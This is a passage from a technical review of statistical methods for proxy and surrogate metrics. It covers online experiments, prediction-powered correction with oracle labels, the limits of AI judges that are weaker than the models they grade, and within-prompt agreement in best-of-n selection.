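Most workshop participants thought an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft researchers had reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result became significant in the opposite direction. Participants suspected that published work exaggerates the problem, since reversals make interesting papers. But Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies run long experiments mostly on their most important changes.

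The known reversals are concentrated in three areas, the first of which is content quality and relevance. Facebook ranked the feed with fewer quality terms for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more impressions (items shown to them), but after two years they were less active than other users. A one-month test would therefore have favoured removing the quality terms.

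YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results. At first they searched more to complete the same task, but they gradually came back less often.

Aggressive monetisation can also raise a game's revenue this month but lower it later, because players who are pressed to spend leave. Pricing results can reverse when customers book ahead, as at Airbnb, because the best price for a night depends on how far away it is and a short test covers only part of the booking period.

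Effects more often change size than sign over time. In a Pinterest experiment, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first but by only 2.5 per cent later. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The size matters if a change also has drawbacks, because a 7 per cent gain might outweigh them when a 2.5 per cent gain would not.

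Participants agreed that the short-run effect on the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-run effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite the 95 per cent agreement at Netflix as a limit on how much an elaborate index could improve. This limit applies to overall agreement, but an index that found more of the missed 35 per cent of launches would still be valuable. The simple approach also has no obvious version for outcomes such as monthly active users, which a one-week test cannot measure, or trip bookings, which few people make in any given week.

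When participants wanted to combine several metrics, they preferred to learn the weights from experiments rather than ordinary records, where a common cause such as free time can affect both the metrics and the long-term outcome. They also preferred simple combinations, since managers want to know why a score moved. But learning the weights from experiments alone requires at least as many long-run experiments as there are metrics, and many companies have too few.

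### Sampling error that two metrics share

Online experiments have the same problem as the ovarian cancer trials, where chance differences between groups could make two estimated effects look related. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, for instance, both its clicks and its retention will be higher. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, writes the covariance of the estimated effects across experiments as

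$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\tau^x, \hat\tau^y) = \Sigma_{12} + \Omega_{12}.$$

Here $\hat\tau^x$ and $\hat\tau^y$ are the estimated effects on the candidate metric and the north star, $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of their true effects, and $\Omega_{12}$ is the covariance of their sampling errors. Researchers at Netflix, Google and Booking.com have developed methods that remove $\Omega_{12}$, which improves estimates of $\Sigma_{12}$. Provenzano asked whether removing $\Omega_{12}$ also improves the ranking of candidate metrics.

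Take two candidates:

| | True-effect covariance | Shared error | Observed covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Metric B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Metric A is the better proxy, and it ranks first with or without the correction, but subtracting the shared error reduces its lead from 0.8 to 0.2. The observed covariances come from a limited number of experiments, so the lead has a standard error, which the subtraction barely changes. If that standard error is 0.4, the uncorrected ranking is right about 98 per cent of the time and the corrected one only 69 per cent. For the corrected ranking to be right as often, the standard error must be a quarter as large, which requires 16 times as many experiments.

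The example depends on the better metric having the larger shared error. If Metric B's shared error were 1.4, its observed covariance would be 2.2, and the uncorrected ranking would put it first. Clickbait could cause this. Users who click a lot tend to stay, but a change that only makes headlines more tempting raises clicks without making anyone stay. Running more experiments would then only make the wrong ranking more certain.

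Provenzano tested which case applied in an archive of 262 experiments from one consumer platform, with 69 candidate metrics and profit as the north star. To measure true alignment, Provenzano split each experiment's customers into two random halves and compared the effect on the candidate in one half with the effect on profit in the other. Different customers have independent sampling errors, so there was no shared error to subtract. Ranking the candidates by shared error, expressed as a correlation, gave a similar order to ranking them by this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But most of the candidates were combinations of the same 14 basic metrics, and among those 14 alone the rank correlation was 0.50, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

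The archive also contained little information about profit. Only about 10 per cent of the variance in the estimated profit effects came from true effects, and the rest was sampling error. A few experiments dominated the comparisons so heavily that, for a typical candidate, the archive was equivalent to about ten equally influential experiments. In simulations that reproduced these conditions, Provenzano knew the correct ranking and supplied each correction with the exact shared error.

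| Treatment of the shared error | Pairs of metrics in the right order | Share of the true top five found |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with an adjustment for noise in the candidate | 85% | 52% |
| Kept, no correction | 82% | 67% |
| Partly removed | 79% | 41% |
| Removed, ranked by slope | 74% | 34% |
| Removed, ranked by a standardised score | 65% | 21% |

The mild adjustment in the first row orders the most pairs correctly, but a platform that wants a short list would do better with no correction. The uncorrected method did well because the shared error contained information about which metrics were good. When Provenzano set that error to zero in the simulation, the method ordered only 60 per cent of pairs correctly and did worse than nearly all the corrections.

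Removing the error improves the choice of metric when the error does not itself help to rank the candidates, or when there is enough data to make the smaller gaps between them clear. At this archive's level of noise, ranking by the corrected slope did not beat the uncorrected method even with 1,000 experiments. When true effects accounted for 60 per cent of the variance in north-star effects, it did better with 262 experiments, and at 95 per cent it did better with 50. These thresholds come from simulations based on one archive, so a company should repeat the split-customer test on its own data before deciding.

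### Scoring a launch rule on separate users

A company that has chosen a metric still needs a launch rule, such as "launch the version with the largest significant gain in watch time". In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) score a rule by its cumulative return, which is the total effect it would have had on the north star metric if it had decided every past experiment.

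Their analysis explains why a proxy can be a better basis for launches than the north star itself. Suppose the true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the company launches every change with a positive estimated effect on the proxy. The average gain per test is then

$$0.40\,\sigma_Y\,\rho\,\sqrt{r},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the true north-star effects, $\rho$ is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and on the north star, and *r* is the reliability of the estimated proxy effects, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true effects. In Provenzano's archive, the reliability was 0.104 for profit and 0.759 for the median candidate. Using profit itself means $\rho = 1$, so $\rho\sqrt{r} = 0.32$. A proxy with that median reliability and a correlation of only 0.6 gives 0.52, and so a gain about 60 per cent larger.

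Measuring a launch rule's return on the same users whose results decided the launches overestimates it. The rule tends to select changes that had lucky results, and because the proxy and the north star share sampling error, the same luck raises the estimated effect on the north star. Provenzano calculated the size of this bias, known as the winner's curse, for the case where every true effect is zero and the rule launches on a significant proxy result. The median candidate appeared to gain 0.83 standard errors on the north star when measured on the same users, and practically zero when measured on separate users. Adding more experiments of the same size does not remove the bias.

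Chou and colleagues therefore divide the users in each past experiment at random into, say, ten groups. They use the rule to select a version from the data in nine groups, then estimate that version's north-star effect in the tenth. They repeat this with each group in turn and average the results. The estimate tends to be slightly low because each selection uses only 90 per cent of the users, but using more groups reduces this error.

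They used the method to compare three launch rules on 123 past tests at Netflix. The first rule relied on the existing proxy and the second on a new one. The third launched the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, provided that either proxy showed a significant gain. The third rule looked far better than the second when the same users were used to choose a version and measure its effect, but the two were about equal when separate users were used. The third still beat the existing rule by an estimated 33 per cent, and Netflix adopted it. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but switching had little downside and the possible gain was large. The estimate assumes that launching one change does not alter the effects of the others.

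Provenzano checked the simulated results on real experiments, ranking metrics on one half of the archive and measuring the returns from their launches on the other, with different users in each half. The correlation with those returns was 0.25 for the uncorrected ranking and 0.12 for the ranking by standardised score with the shared error removed. Six of the seven differences from the uncorrected method had the sign that the simulation predicted, although none was individually statistically significant. When Provenzano measured launches and returns on the same users, the uncorrected method's correlation rose to 0.56.

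The best launch rule also depends on the size of the test. A larger test can detect smaller effects on the proxy, even when the change does not affect the north star. In one of Chou's simulated settings, the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8. A change with no effect on the north star passes a 5 per cent significance test on the proxy about 28 per cent of the time with 1,000 users per group, and about 45 per cent of the time with 20,000.

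Chou combines the two metrics, giving the north star more weight in larger tests. In a Netflix programme where clicks were the proxy and plays were the north star, Chou estimated the best weights from 15 tests. Clicks received all the weight in tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group, 52 per cent at 5 million and about 10 per cent at 25 million.

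## Correcting a proxy with a limited number of oracle labels

A team with proxy scores for every item and oracle labels for a few can combine the two by measuring the proxy's average error on the labelled items and subtracting it from the proxy's average on the rest. The proxy's average alone may be biased, and the average of the labels alone is imprecise, though unbiased if the team chose the items at random. Survey statisticians call this combined estimate the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with predictions from any machine-learning model.

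For an average, suppose *n* items have both a proxy score $S_i$ and an oracle score $O_i$, and *N* other items have only a proxy score $\tilde S_j$. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde S_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (S_i - O_i),$$

and its 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{S-O}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_S}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{S-O}$ is the variance of the proxy's errors and $\sigma^2_S$ the variance of its scores. If the labelled items are a random sample, the proxy's error on them is on average the same as its error on the rest. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the proxy is.

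Suppose a company has 10,000 answers from its assistant and oracle grades for a random 200. On the graded answers, the AI judge's average score is 0.73 and the oracle's is 0.55, so the judge's average is 0.18 too high. The judge's average on the other answers is 0.72, so the corrected average is 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. The table assumes standard deviations of 0.25 for the oracle's scores, 0.20 for the judge's and 0.15 for the difference between them.

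| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores only | 0.72 | 0.716 to 0.724 |
| Oracle's grades only | 0.55 | 0.515 to 0.585 |
| Corrected average | 0.54 | 0.519 to 0.561 |

The interval computed from the judge alone is much narrower than the others, but it is far from the correct value. The correction removes only the judge's errors relative to the oracle, so if the oracle overrates long answers, the corrected average will have the same bias.

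The calculation also assumes that the proxy was not trained on the labelled items. A model that has memorised them makes unusually small errors on them, so the correction is too small. A team with only one set of labels can divide it into, say, five parts, train the model on four, measure its errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports that a method of this kind is consistently more powerful than setting aside some labels only for training.

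### Weighting the correction

The corrected average can be less precise than the labels alone. If the proxy and the oracle have the same variance and a correlation of 0.3, the difference between them has 1.4 times the variance of the oracle's scores. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar O_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar S_{\text{rest}} - \bar S_{\text{labelled}}).$$

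With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the plain correction, which gives 0.55 + (0.72 − 0.73) = 0.54 in the example. If the labelled items are a random sample, the difference in brackets is zero on average, so every fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate and the team can choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. With many unlabelled items, this λ is the covariance of the proxy and oracle scores divided by the variance of the proxy scores.

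The same idea works for the effect of a treatment. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, considers experiments in which every user has short-term data but only some have a long-term outcome *Y*. A model predicts the outcome, $\hat Y$, from the short-term data, and the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_Y^{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat\tau_{\hat Y}^{\text{all}} - \hat\tau_{\hat Y}^{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

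Each term on the right is a difference between the averages of the treated and control groups. Suppose a streaming service tests a change on 10,000 users and knows the six-month retention of a random 2,000 of them. Among those 2,000, the change raised retention by 1.0 percentage points, while the model predicted 1.4. For all 10,000 users, the model predicts 2.0. The gap between the two predictions suggests that the labelled users responded less than the others, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate rises to 1.0 + 0.5 × (2.0 − 1.4) = 1.3 points. The surrogate index, which uses only the predictions, would give 2.0.

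When the proxy has no bias, the plain correction only adds noise. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) prove in *proxymate*, a description of Meta's software for checking proxies, that correcting an already adequate proxy increases the mean squared error. If the judge in the company's example were unbiased, its raw average would have a standard error of 0.002, and subtracting an estimated error of about zero would raise the standard error to 0.011. But the company needs labels to find out whether its judge is unbiased.

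### How many labels a proxy can save

With unlimited proxy scores, the variance of the weighted estimate is the variance of $O - \lambda S$ divided by *n*. At the best λ, this equals

$$\frac{\sigma_O^2}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the oracle. A proxy therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

| Correlation | Equivalent multiple of the labels |
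|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

A correlation of 0.7 between the proxy and the oracle only halves the number of labels a team needs. This is the most a proxy with that correlation can save, and it saves less when the team has fewer proxy scores. If the team has labelled half of all its items, adding the proxy makes its estimate only as precise as one from 1.3 times as many labels.

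Noise in the oracle also limits how many labels a proxy can save, because it lowers the correlation between proxy and oracle. If the oracle has a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect proxy would help only as much as collecting a third more labels.

### Judges no better than the model they grade

Developers most want to save labels when they test a new model that may be better than any available judge, but a weak judge can rank such models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets the same 85 and 5 more. A shares 15 of the judge's wrong answers and B shares only 10, so a developer who used the judge's answers as the key would score A at 95 per cent and B at 90.

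Correcting each model's score with oracle labels removes this bias, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how many labels the judge can save. They consider answers that are either right or wrong and a judge that passes or fails them. Let *b* be the share of the model's answers that are right, and *a* the share on which the judge agrees with the oracle. If $0.5 \le a \le b$, then $\rho^2 \le 0.5$. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method that uses only the scores has a smaller variance than the weighted correction. Therefore, when $0.5 \le a \le b$, the judge can save at most half of the labels, however many answers it grades.

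Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. The judge fails all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones, so it agrees with the oracle 90 per cent of the time. Every answer it passes is right, as are half of those it fails. Given the verdict, the remaining variance in correctness is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge. Using the judge is therefore equivalent to having 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 times as many oracle labels.

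A judge that often agrees with the oracle can also be useless. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and the judge passes a random 95 per cent of its answers, the judge agrees with the oracle on 90.5 per cent of them. The judge's average is exactly right too, but nobody would know that without labels, and its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong.

Dorner and colleagues used real scores to calculate how much a judge could at most reduce the number of oracle labels needed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. Adding a judge was equivalent to multiplying the number of oracle labels by a factor of less than two, and often much less, except when the strongest judge graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where the oracle was an expert's preference, the factor with GPT-4 as the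 judge was below two for all six models. Using the probability that a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a yes or no, helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was five points lower than the judge's.

These judges date from 2024 and earlier, but the limit depends only on how good the judge is relative to the model it grades, and it is higher when the judge is better. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a set of labels can be as useful as one up to four times its size. A judge can be much better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer wants to test a small, cheap model.

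### Calibrating a judge on 5 per cent of the answers

Landesberg and Narayan first convert the judge's scores to the oracle's scale by fitting a non-decreasing curve that gives the average oracle score at each judge score. For example, if answers that the judge scores 0.8 have an average oracle score of 0.6, the curve converts 0.8 to 0.6. A second version also takes answer length into account. The final estimate adds the average error that remains on the labelled answers, as in prediction-powered inference. A curve fitted to the score alone cannot change which of two answers the judge prefers, so this calibration improves averages but does not help choose a single answer.

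The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. Three used Llama 3.3 70B, one with standard instructions, one with the same instructions but a different random seed, and one with altered instructions. The fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth gave deliberately confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer, was the oracle.

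With all the prompts and oracle labels for 5 per cent of them, the method ordered 99 per cent of pairs of policies correctly. Across all sample sizes and shares of labels, it averaged 94.4 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for the raw judge. Calibration without the adjustment for length averaged only 91.8 per cent. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy, which made the task easier. The policies in another pair differed only in their random seed, so there was almost no real difference between them to detect.

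Calibration made a much larger difference to the confidence intervals. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it should be 95 per cent for a 95 per cent interval. The intervals around the raw judge's averages never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, because they accounted for the noise in the scores but not the bias. Calibrating the scores but treating the fitted curve as exact gave coverage of only 15 to 52 per cent. Refitting the curve on many random resamples of the data and applying the correction for the remaining error raised coverage to about 95 per cent. These figures exclude the deliberately bad policy.

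Grading every answer with GPT-5 would have cost $55, about 14 times the $4.05 cost of the calibrated judge. The $4.05 assumes that all five policies share one set of about 250 labels. It also excludes the audits that Landesberg and Narayan recommend, which involve labeling 50 to 200 answers from each new policy to test whether the calibrated scores are right on average. Auditing four policies would add $0.44 to $1.76, and full GPT-5 grading would then cost 9 to 12 times as much as the calibrated judge. It would be fairer to compare the calibrated judge with GPT-5 grading fewer answers, since $4.05 would also pay for about 370 GPT-5 labels per policy.

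The 14-fold saving can exceed the factor-of-two limit because that limit applies to methods that are unbiased for each model whatever the judge's errors are. A shared curve is unbiased only if the judge makes similar errors on every policy. The audit found no significant error on the three ordinary policies, but the calibrated judge overrated the deliberately bad one by 0.31, though it still correctly ranked that policy last. A small audit can miss errors smaller than this. If the errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over 50 labels has a margin of error of about 0.055, which is larger than the difference between many competing systems.

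Calibration also depends on the mix of answers in the labelled sample, because the same judge score implies a lower chance that an answer is good when good answers are rarer. Landesberg and Narayan compared calibration with an older correction, which uses the judge's error rates to work out the share of good answers from its pass rate. For example, if the pass rate is $0.2 + 0.7p$, where *p* is the share of good answers, a pass rate of 41 per cent implies that *p* is 30 per cent. On preference data, the calibrated estimates had intervals about nine times narrower than those from the older correction. But when only 30 per cent of the calibration sample belonged to the class that made up 51 per cent of the test set, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low, while the older correction was off by less than 0.01.

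### Seven estimators under eleven conditions

Chen compared seven ways of estimating a long-term effect in eleven simulated settings. In the simplest, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. In others, part of the effect bypasses the surrogate, the relation between surrogate and outcome changes over time, or the surrogate moves in the wrong direction. The table shows results for experiments with 10,000 users, 20 per cent of whom have a known outcome. The typical error is the root mean squared error when nothing bypasses the surrogate and the true effect is 0.15.

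| Estimator | Typical error | Coverage, no bypass | Coverage, 20% bypasses | Coverage, 40% bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled outcomes only | 0.071 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| One surrogate, rescaled | 0.028 | 91% | 82% | 6% |
| Surrogate index | 0.025 | 95% | 68% | 2% |
| Surrogate with weights from past experiments | 0.023 | 95% | 66% | 1% |
| Prediction-powered, with λ | 0.051 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
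| Augmented inverse probability weighting | 0.051 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Augmented inverse probability weighting is closely related to the prediction-powered estimate and can also account for unequal chances of being labelled. The seventh estimator is a weighted average of the surrogate index and the prediction-powered estimate, with less weight on the index the more the two differ.

When the surrogate is valid, the surrogate index is as precise as an estimate from labels alone with nearly eight times as many labels, and the prediction-powered estimate is as precise as one with about twice as many. In a simulated four-week enrolment with a two-week wait for each outcome, the prediction-powered interval at week 2.5 was as narrow as the interval from labels alone at week 3, while the surrogate index at week 2.5 was as precise as the complete data in week 6. But the index loses its advantage if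 the surrogate is not valid. When Chen fitted the index to old data and the slope between surrogate and outcome then rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the index's coverage dropped to 31 per cent.

A biased estimate can be the better basis for launch decisions. Chen simulated portfolios of 200 small experiments, half of them with no true effect, and launched every change with a significant positive result. Using the labelled outcomes alone missed 84 per cent of the possible gain, the prediction-powered estimate missed 74 per cent, and the surrogate index missed only 40 per cent. The index did better because it was precise enough to detect many more of the small improvements. The ranking held when the surrogate pointed the wrong way in 10 per cent of the experiments, but the index then missed 55 per cent of the gain and led to about three harmful launches per portfolio instead of 0.2.

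### Violations too small to detect

An experiment with some labelled outcomes can test the surrogate index. If the index is right, it should differ from the prediction-powered estimate only by chance, so Chen divides the difference between the two by its standard error. However, this difference is much noisier than the index. When 20 per cent of the effect bypasses the surrogate, the index is too low by about 0.036. This bias is roughly one and a half times the index's standard error, enough to reduce its coverage to 68 per cent. But it is less than one standard error of the difference, so the test detected the problem in only 14 per cent of the simulated experiments.

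Chen found that, with 10,000 users, a bypass of 9 to 37 per cent of the effect reduces the index's coverage below 90 per cent, yet the test fails to detect it more than half the time. With 100,000 users, the range is 3 to 16 per cent. More data makes a given violation easier to detect, but it also narrows the index's interval, so smaller biases become harmful. The exact ranges apply only to this simulated setting.

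The same thing happened with real data from the Hillstrom experiment, which randomly sent marketing emails to two thirds of 64,000 customers. Chen used a visit to the shop's website as the surrogate and a purchase as the outcome, hid 80 per cent of the outcomes at random, and repeated this 500 times. The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6 to 16.7 per cent. They also raised the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4 to 6.4 per cent, which an index built on visits misses. Multiplying the 6.1-point rise in visits by the overall purchase rate among visitors, about 6.15 per cent, gives an effect on the purchase rate of 0.37 percentage points, but the real effect was 0.50.

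The surrogate index was 24.9 per cent too low on average, and its intervals contained the full-data effect only 7.2 per cent of the time. The test detected a problem in only 11 per cent of the repetitions, so the seventh estimator kept most of its weight on the index and was still 10.7 per cent too low. The prediction-powered estimate was almost unbiased, and its intervals had 97 per cent coverage. However, its typical error was only about 3 per cent smaller than when using the labels alone, because visits are a weak predictor of whether a customer will buy.

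Chen then took samples of different sizes from an advertising experiment that the company Criteo ran with 14 million users, again with visits as the surrogate and 20 per cent of the outcomes known.

| Users in the sample | Coverage, surrogate index | Coverage, prediction-powered | Violation detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 66% | 85% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 94% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 95% | 22% |
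| 1,000,000 | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| 3,000,000 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

Chen therefore recommends choosing the prediction-powered estimate as the main analysis before looking at the data, and using the surrogate index only to check how much the result depends on the method. A team that wants to rely on the index needs independent evidence for it, such as earlier validation studies, because a test that finds no disagreement is weak evidence that the index is right.

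### When the labels are unrepresentative or the outcome is rare

The correction is valid only if the proxy's errors on the labelled items are typical of its errors on the rest. Suppose a classifier estimates that 2 per cent of all posts on a platform are scams, and moderators label only posts that users have flagged. Among the flagged posts, the classifier's estimate is 60 per cent and the moderators find 50 per cent. Subtracting this ten-point error from the platform-wide estimate gives an impossible −8 per cent. Darmon and colleagues therefore check whether the labelled sample is representative before they correct anything.

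Weighting can correct for uneven review if every post has a known chance of being reviewed. When moderators review half of the flagged posts and 1 per cent of the others, each reviewed post counts 2 times if it was flagged and 100 times if not. If the chances are unknown, a team has to estimate them from recorded characteristics, which works only if those characteristics explain the selection. Weighting cannot account for a type of post that moderators never review.

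In an experiment that is still running, the users with known outcomes are the ones who joined first. This doesn't bias the correction if early and late users respond alike. Chen simulated a treatment whose effect grew during enrolment without changing the surrogate. The prediction-powered estimate was 34 per cent too low and its coverage was 57 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when the labels were chosen at random. The early users' data don't show the later increase, so a team can only report the result as the effect on early users.

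In another simulation, the kind of user who joined changed over time, and recorded characteristics captured the change. The surrogate index was almost unbiased, the prediction-powered estimate was 5 per cent too low, and the estimate from labelled outcomes alone was 47 per cent too low.

Rare outcomes cause a different problem, which explains the 85 per cent coverage in the Criteo sample of 30,000 users. The usual confidence interval assumes that the average in each group is roughly normally distributed. Only 15 per cent of the users were in the control group, a fifth of those were labelled, and about 0.19 per cent of control users bought something. That leaves about 900 labelled control users and, on average, fewer than two purchases, too few for that assumption to hold. Chen advises counting the labelled events in each group instead of all labels. To expect even 20 labelled purchases in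 Criteo's control group, a team would need more than 10,000 labelled control users.

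## Measuring agreement when one candidate is chosen from several

A proxy can correlate strongly with the oracle and still pick the worse answer every time, for example on a set of three prompts with two answers each.

| Prompt | Oracle's scores | Proxy's scores | Oracle's score for the proxy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 |
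| 3 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 |

Across the six answers, the proxy and oracle scores have a correlation of 0.94 and the same average, 0.483. Even so, choosing an answer by its proxy score would give worse results than choosing at random.

Recovery is the share of the gain from perfect selection over random choice that selection by the proxy achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{V_{\text{proxy}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}},$$

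where each *V* is the average oracle score of the chosen answers over all prompts. Perfect selection gives 0.533 in the example, random choice 0.483 and the proxy 0.433, so recovery is −0.05/0.05, or −100 per cent. The averages come before the division, so a prompt whose answers are all equally good causes no trouble.

### Agreement between prompts and within a prompt

Each score is the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average. For answer *i* to prompt *x*, write

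$$S_{xi} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{xi}, \qquad O_{xi} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{xi}.$$

The deviations add up to zero within every prompt, so the cross terms vanish and the covariance splits in two:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,O) = \operatorname{Cov}(\mu^S,\mu^O) + \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon^S,\varepsilon^O).$$

The variances split in the same way. Let $b_S$ and $b_O$ be the shares of the proxy's and the oracle's variance that lie between prompts, and $w_S$ and $w_O$ the shares within them. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

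$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_S b_O} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{w_S w_O}.$$

In the example, differences between prompts account for 97 per cent of the variance in each score. The two scores' prompt averages agree perfectly and their deviations from those averages are exactly opposite, so *r* = 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−1) = 0.94.

A choice among answers to one prompt depends only on the deviations. Every answer to the prompt has the same $\mu^S_x$, and adding the same amount to every score does not change which is highest.

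The split also applies when the oracle only marks each answer as good or bad. If a share $p_x$ of the answers to prompt *x* is good, the variance of the labels is

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_x) + E[p_x(1-p_x)],$$

where the first term is the variance between prompts. Suppose 90 per cent of answers are good on half the prompts and 10 per cent on the other half. The two terms are 0.16 and 0.09. A proxy that gives every answer its prompt's success rate then has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.16/0.25} = 0.8$ with the labels, although it cannot tell any two answers to the same prompt apart.

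Agreement on preferences should be measured by how often the proxy and the oracle rank the same answer in a pair higher. The six answers in the example form 15 pairs. The proxy agrees with the oracle on all 12 pairs that mix prompts but on none of the three that matter, those with two answers to the same prompt, so overall agreement is 80 per cent. With *m* prompts and *n* answers to each, the share of pairs that belong to one prompt is $(n-1)/(mn-1)$. For 5,000 prompts with four answers each, that is 0.015 per cent, so a rank correlation over the whole sample almost entirely reflects differences between prompts. This problem does not arise if people only compare two answers to the same prompt, as voters on Chatbot Arena do.

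A metric can correlate with expert ratings overall and still be useless for choosing among translations of the same sentence. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) examined 26 automatic metrics for English-to-German translation, including a deliberate dummy that uses only the English sentence and so gives every translation of it the same score. Because the dummy had learned which sentences are hard to translate, its overall correlation with expert ratings was 0.262. That ranked it 13th, well ahead of the long-established metric BLEU at 0.149.

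To fix this, Dilanni and Deutsch take the difference in score between every two translations of the same sentence, pool these differences over all sentences, and correlate the metric's differences with the experts'. If every sentence has the same number of translations, this equals $r_{\text{within}}$, and the dummy metric gets exactly zero. BLEU gets 0.151. With pooling, one extreme score can move the result a lot. The alternative is to compute a correlation for each sentence and average them, but then a trivial error can count as much as a serious one if it is the only error among a sentence's translations.

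### A judge that recovers a fifth of the possible gain

Landesberg applies the same split to AI judges in a study of best-of-n. Four similar systems each answered 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and a judge scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg then compared the judge's choices with reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Recovery was 21.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 18.8 to 23.2.

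Differences between prompts made up 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the labels. By the formula, agreement within prompts contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or only 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. If nothing else changed, a judge that could not tell apart answers to the same prompt would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and a judge whose deviations within prompts matched the labels' perfectly would have 0.63. These two judges differ by only about 0.2 in overall correlation, the figure people usually report.

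Ties also made the judge worse at choosing between answers. It gave both answers the same score in 67 per cent of pairs, and where the scores differed, it preferred the better answer 67.6 per cent of the time. In 100 pairs it therefore gets about 22 right and 11 wrong, and ties on the other 67, which leaves the choice to chance. In a run with a recovery of 20.7 per cent, the judge picked the best of the four answers on 31.8 per cent of prompts, compared with about 25 per cent for a random pick.

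The within-prompt correlation provides a simple benchmark for recovery. Suppose the scores within a prompt follow a normal distribution without ties, and both proxy and oracle scores are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with proxy score *s* then has an expected oracle score of $r_{\text{within}}\,s$. The highest of *n* proxy scores is on average as large as the highest of *n* oracle scores, so the expected oracle score of the proxy's choice is $r_{\text{within}}$ times that of the best answer. Recovery therefore equals the within-prompt correlation, whatever the size of the pool. The benchmark for this judge is 27 per cent. Its actual recovery is six points lower, which Landesberg attributes mainly to ties.

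Real data can be much further from the benchmark. On RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7 per cent. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers with two per prompt, the correlation was 0.62 but recovery was 49.5 per cent. Landesberg also ran a pilot in which all four answers came from one model, which resembles how developers use best-of-n. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was 2.2 per cent. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the true recovery could be much higher.

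The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation shrinks when answers to the same prompt really differ. On 512 mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong, differences between problems accounted for only 30 per cent of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was about 30 per cent.

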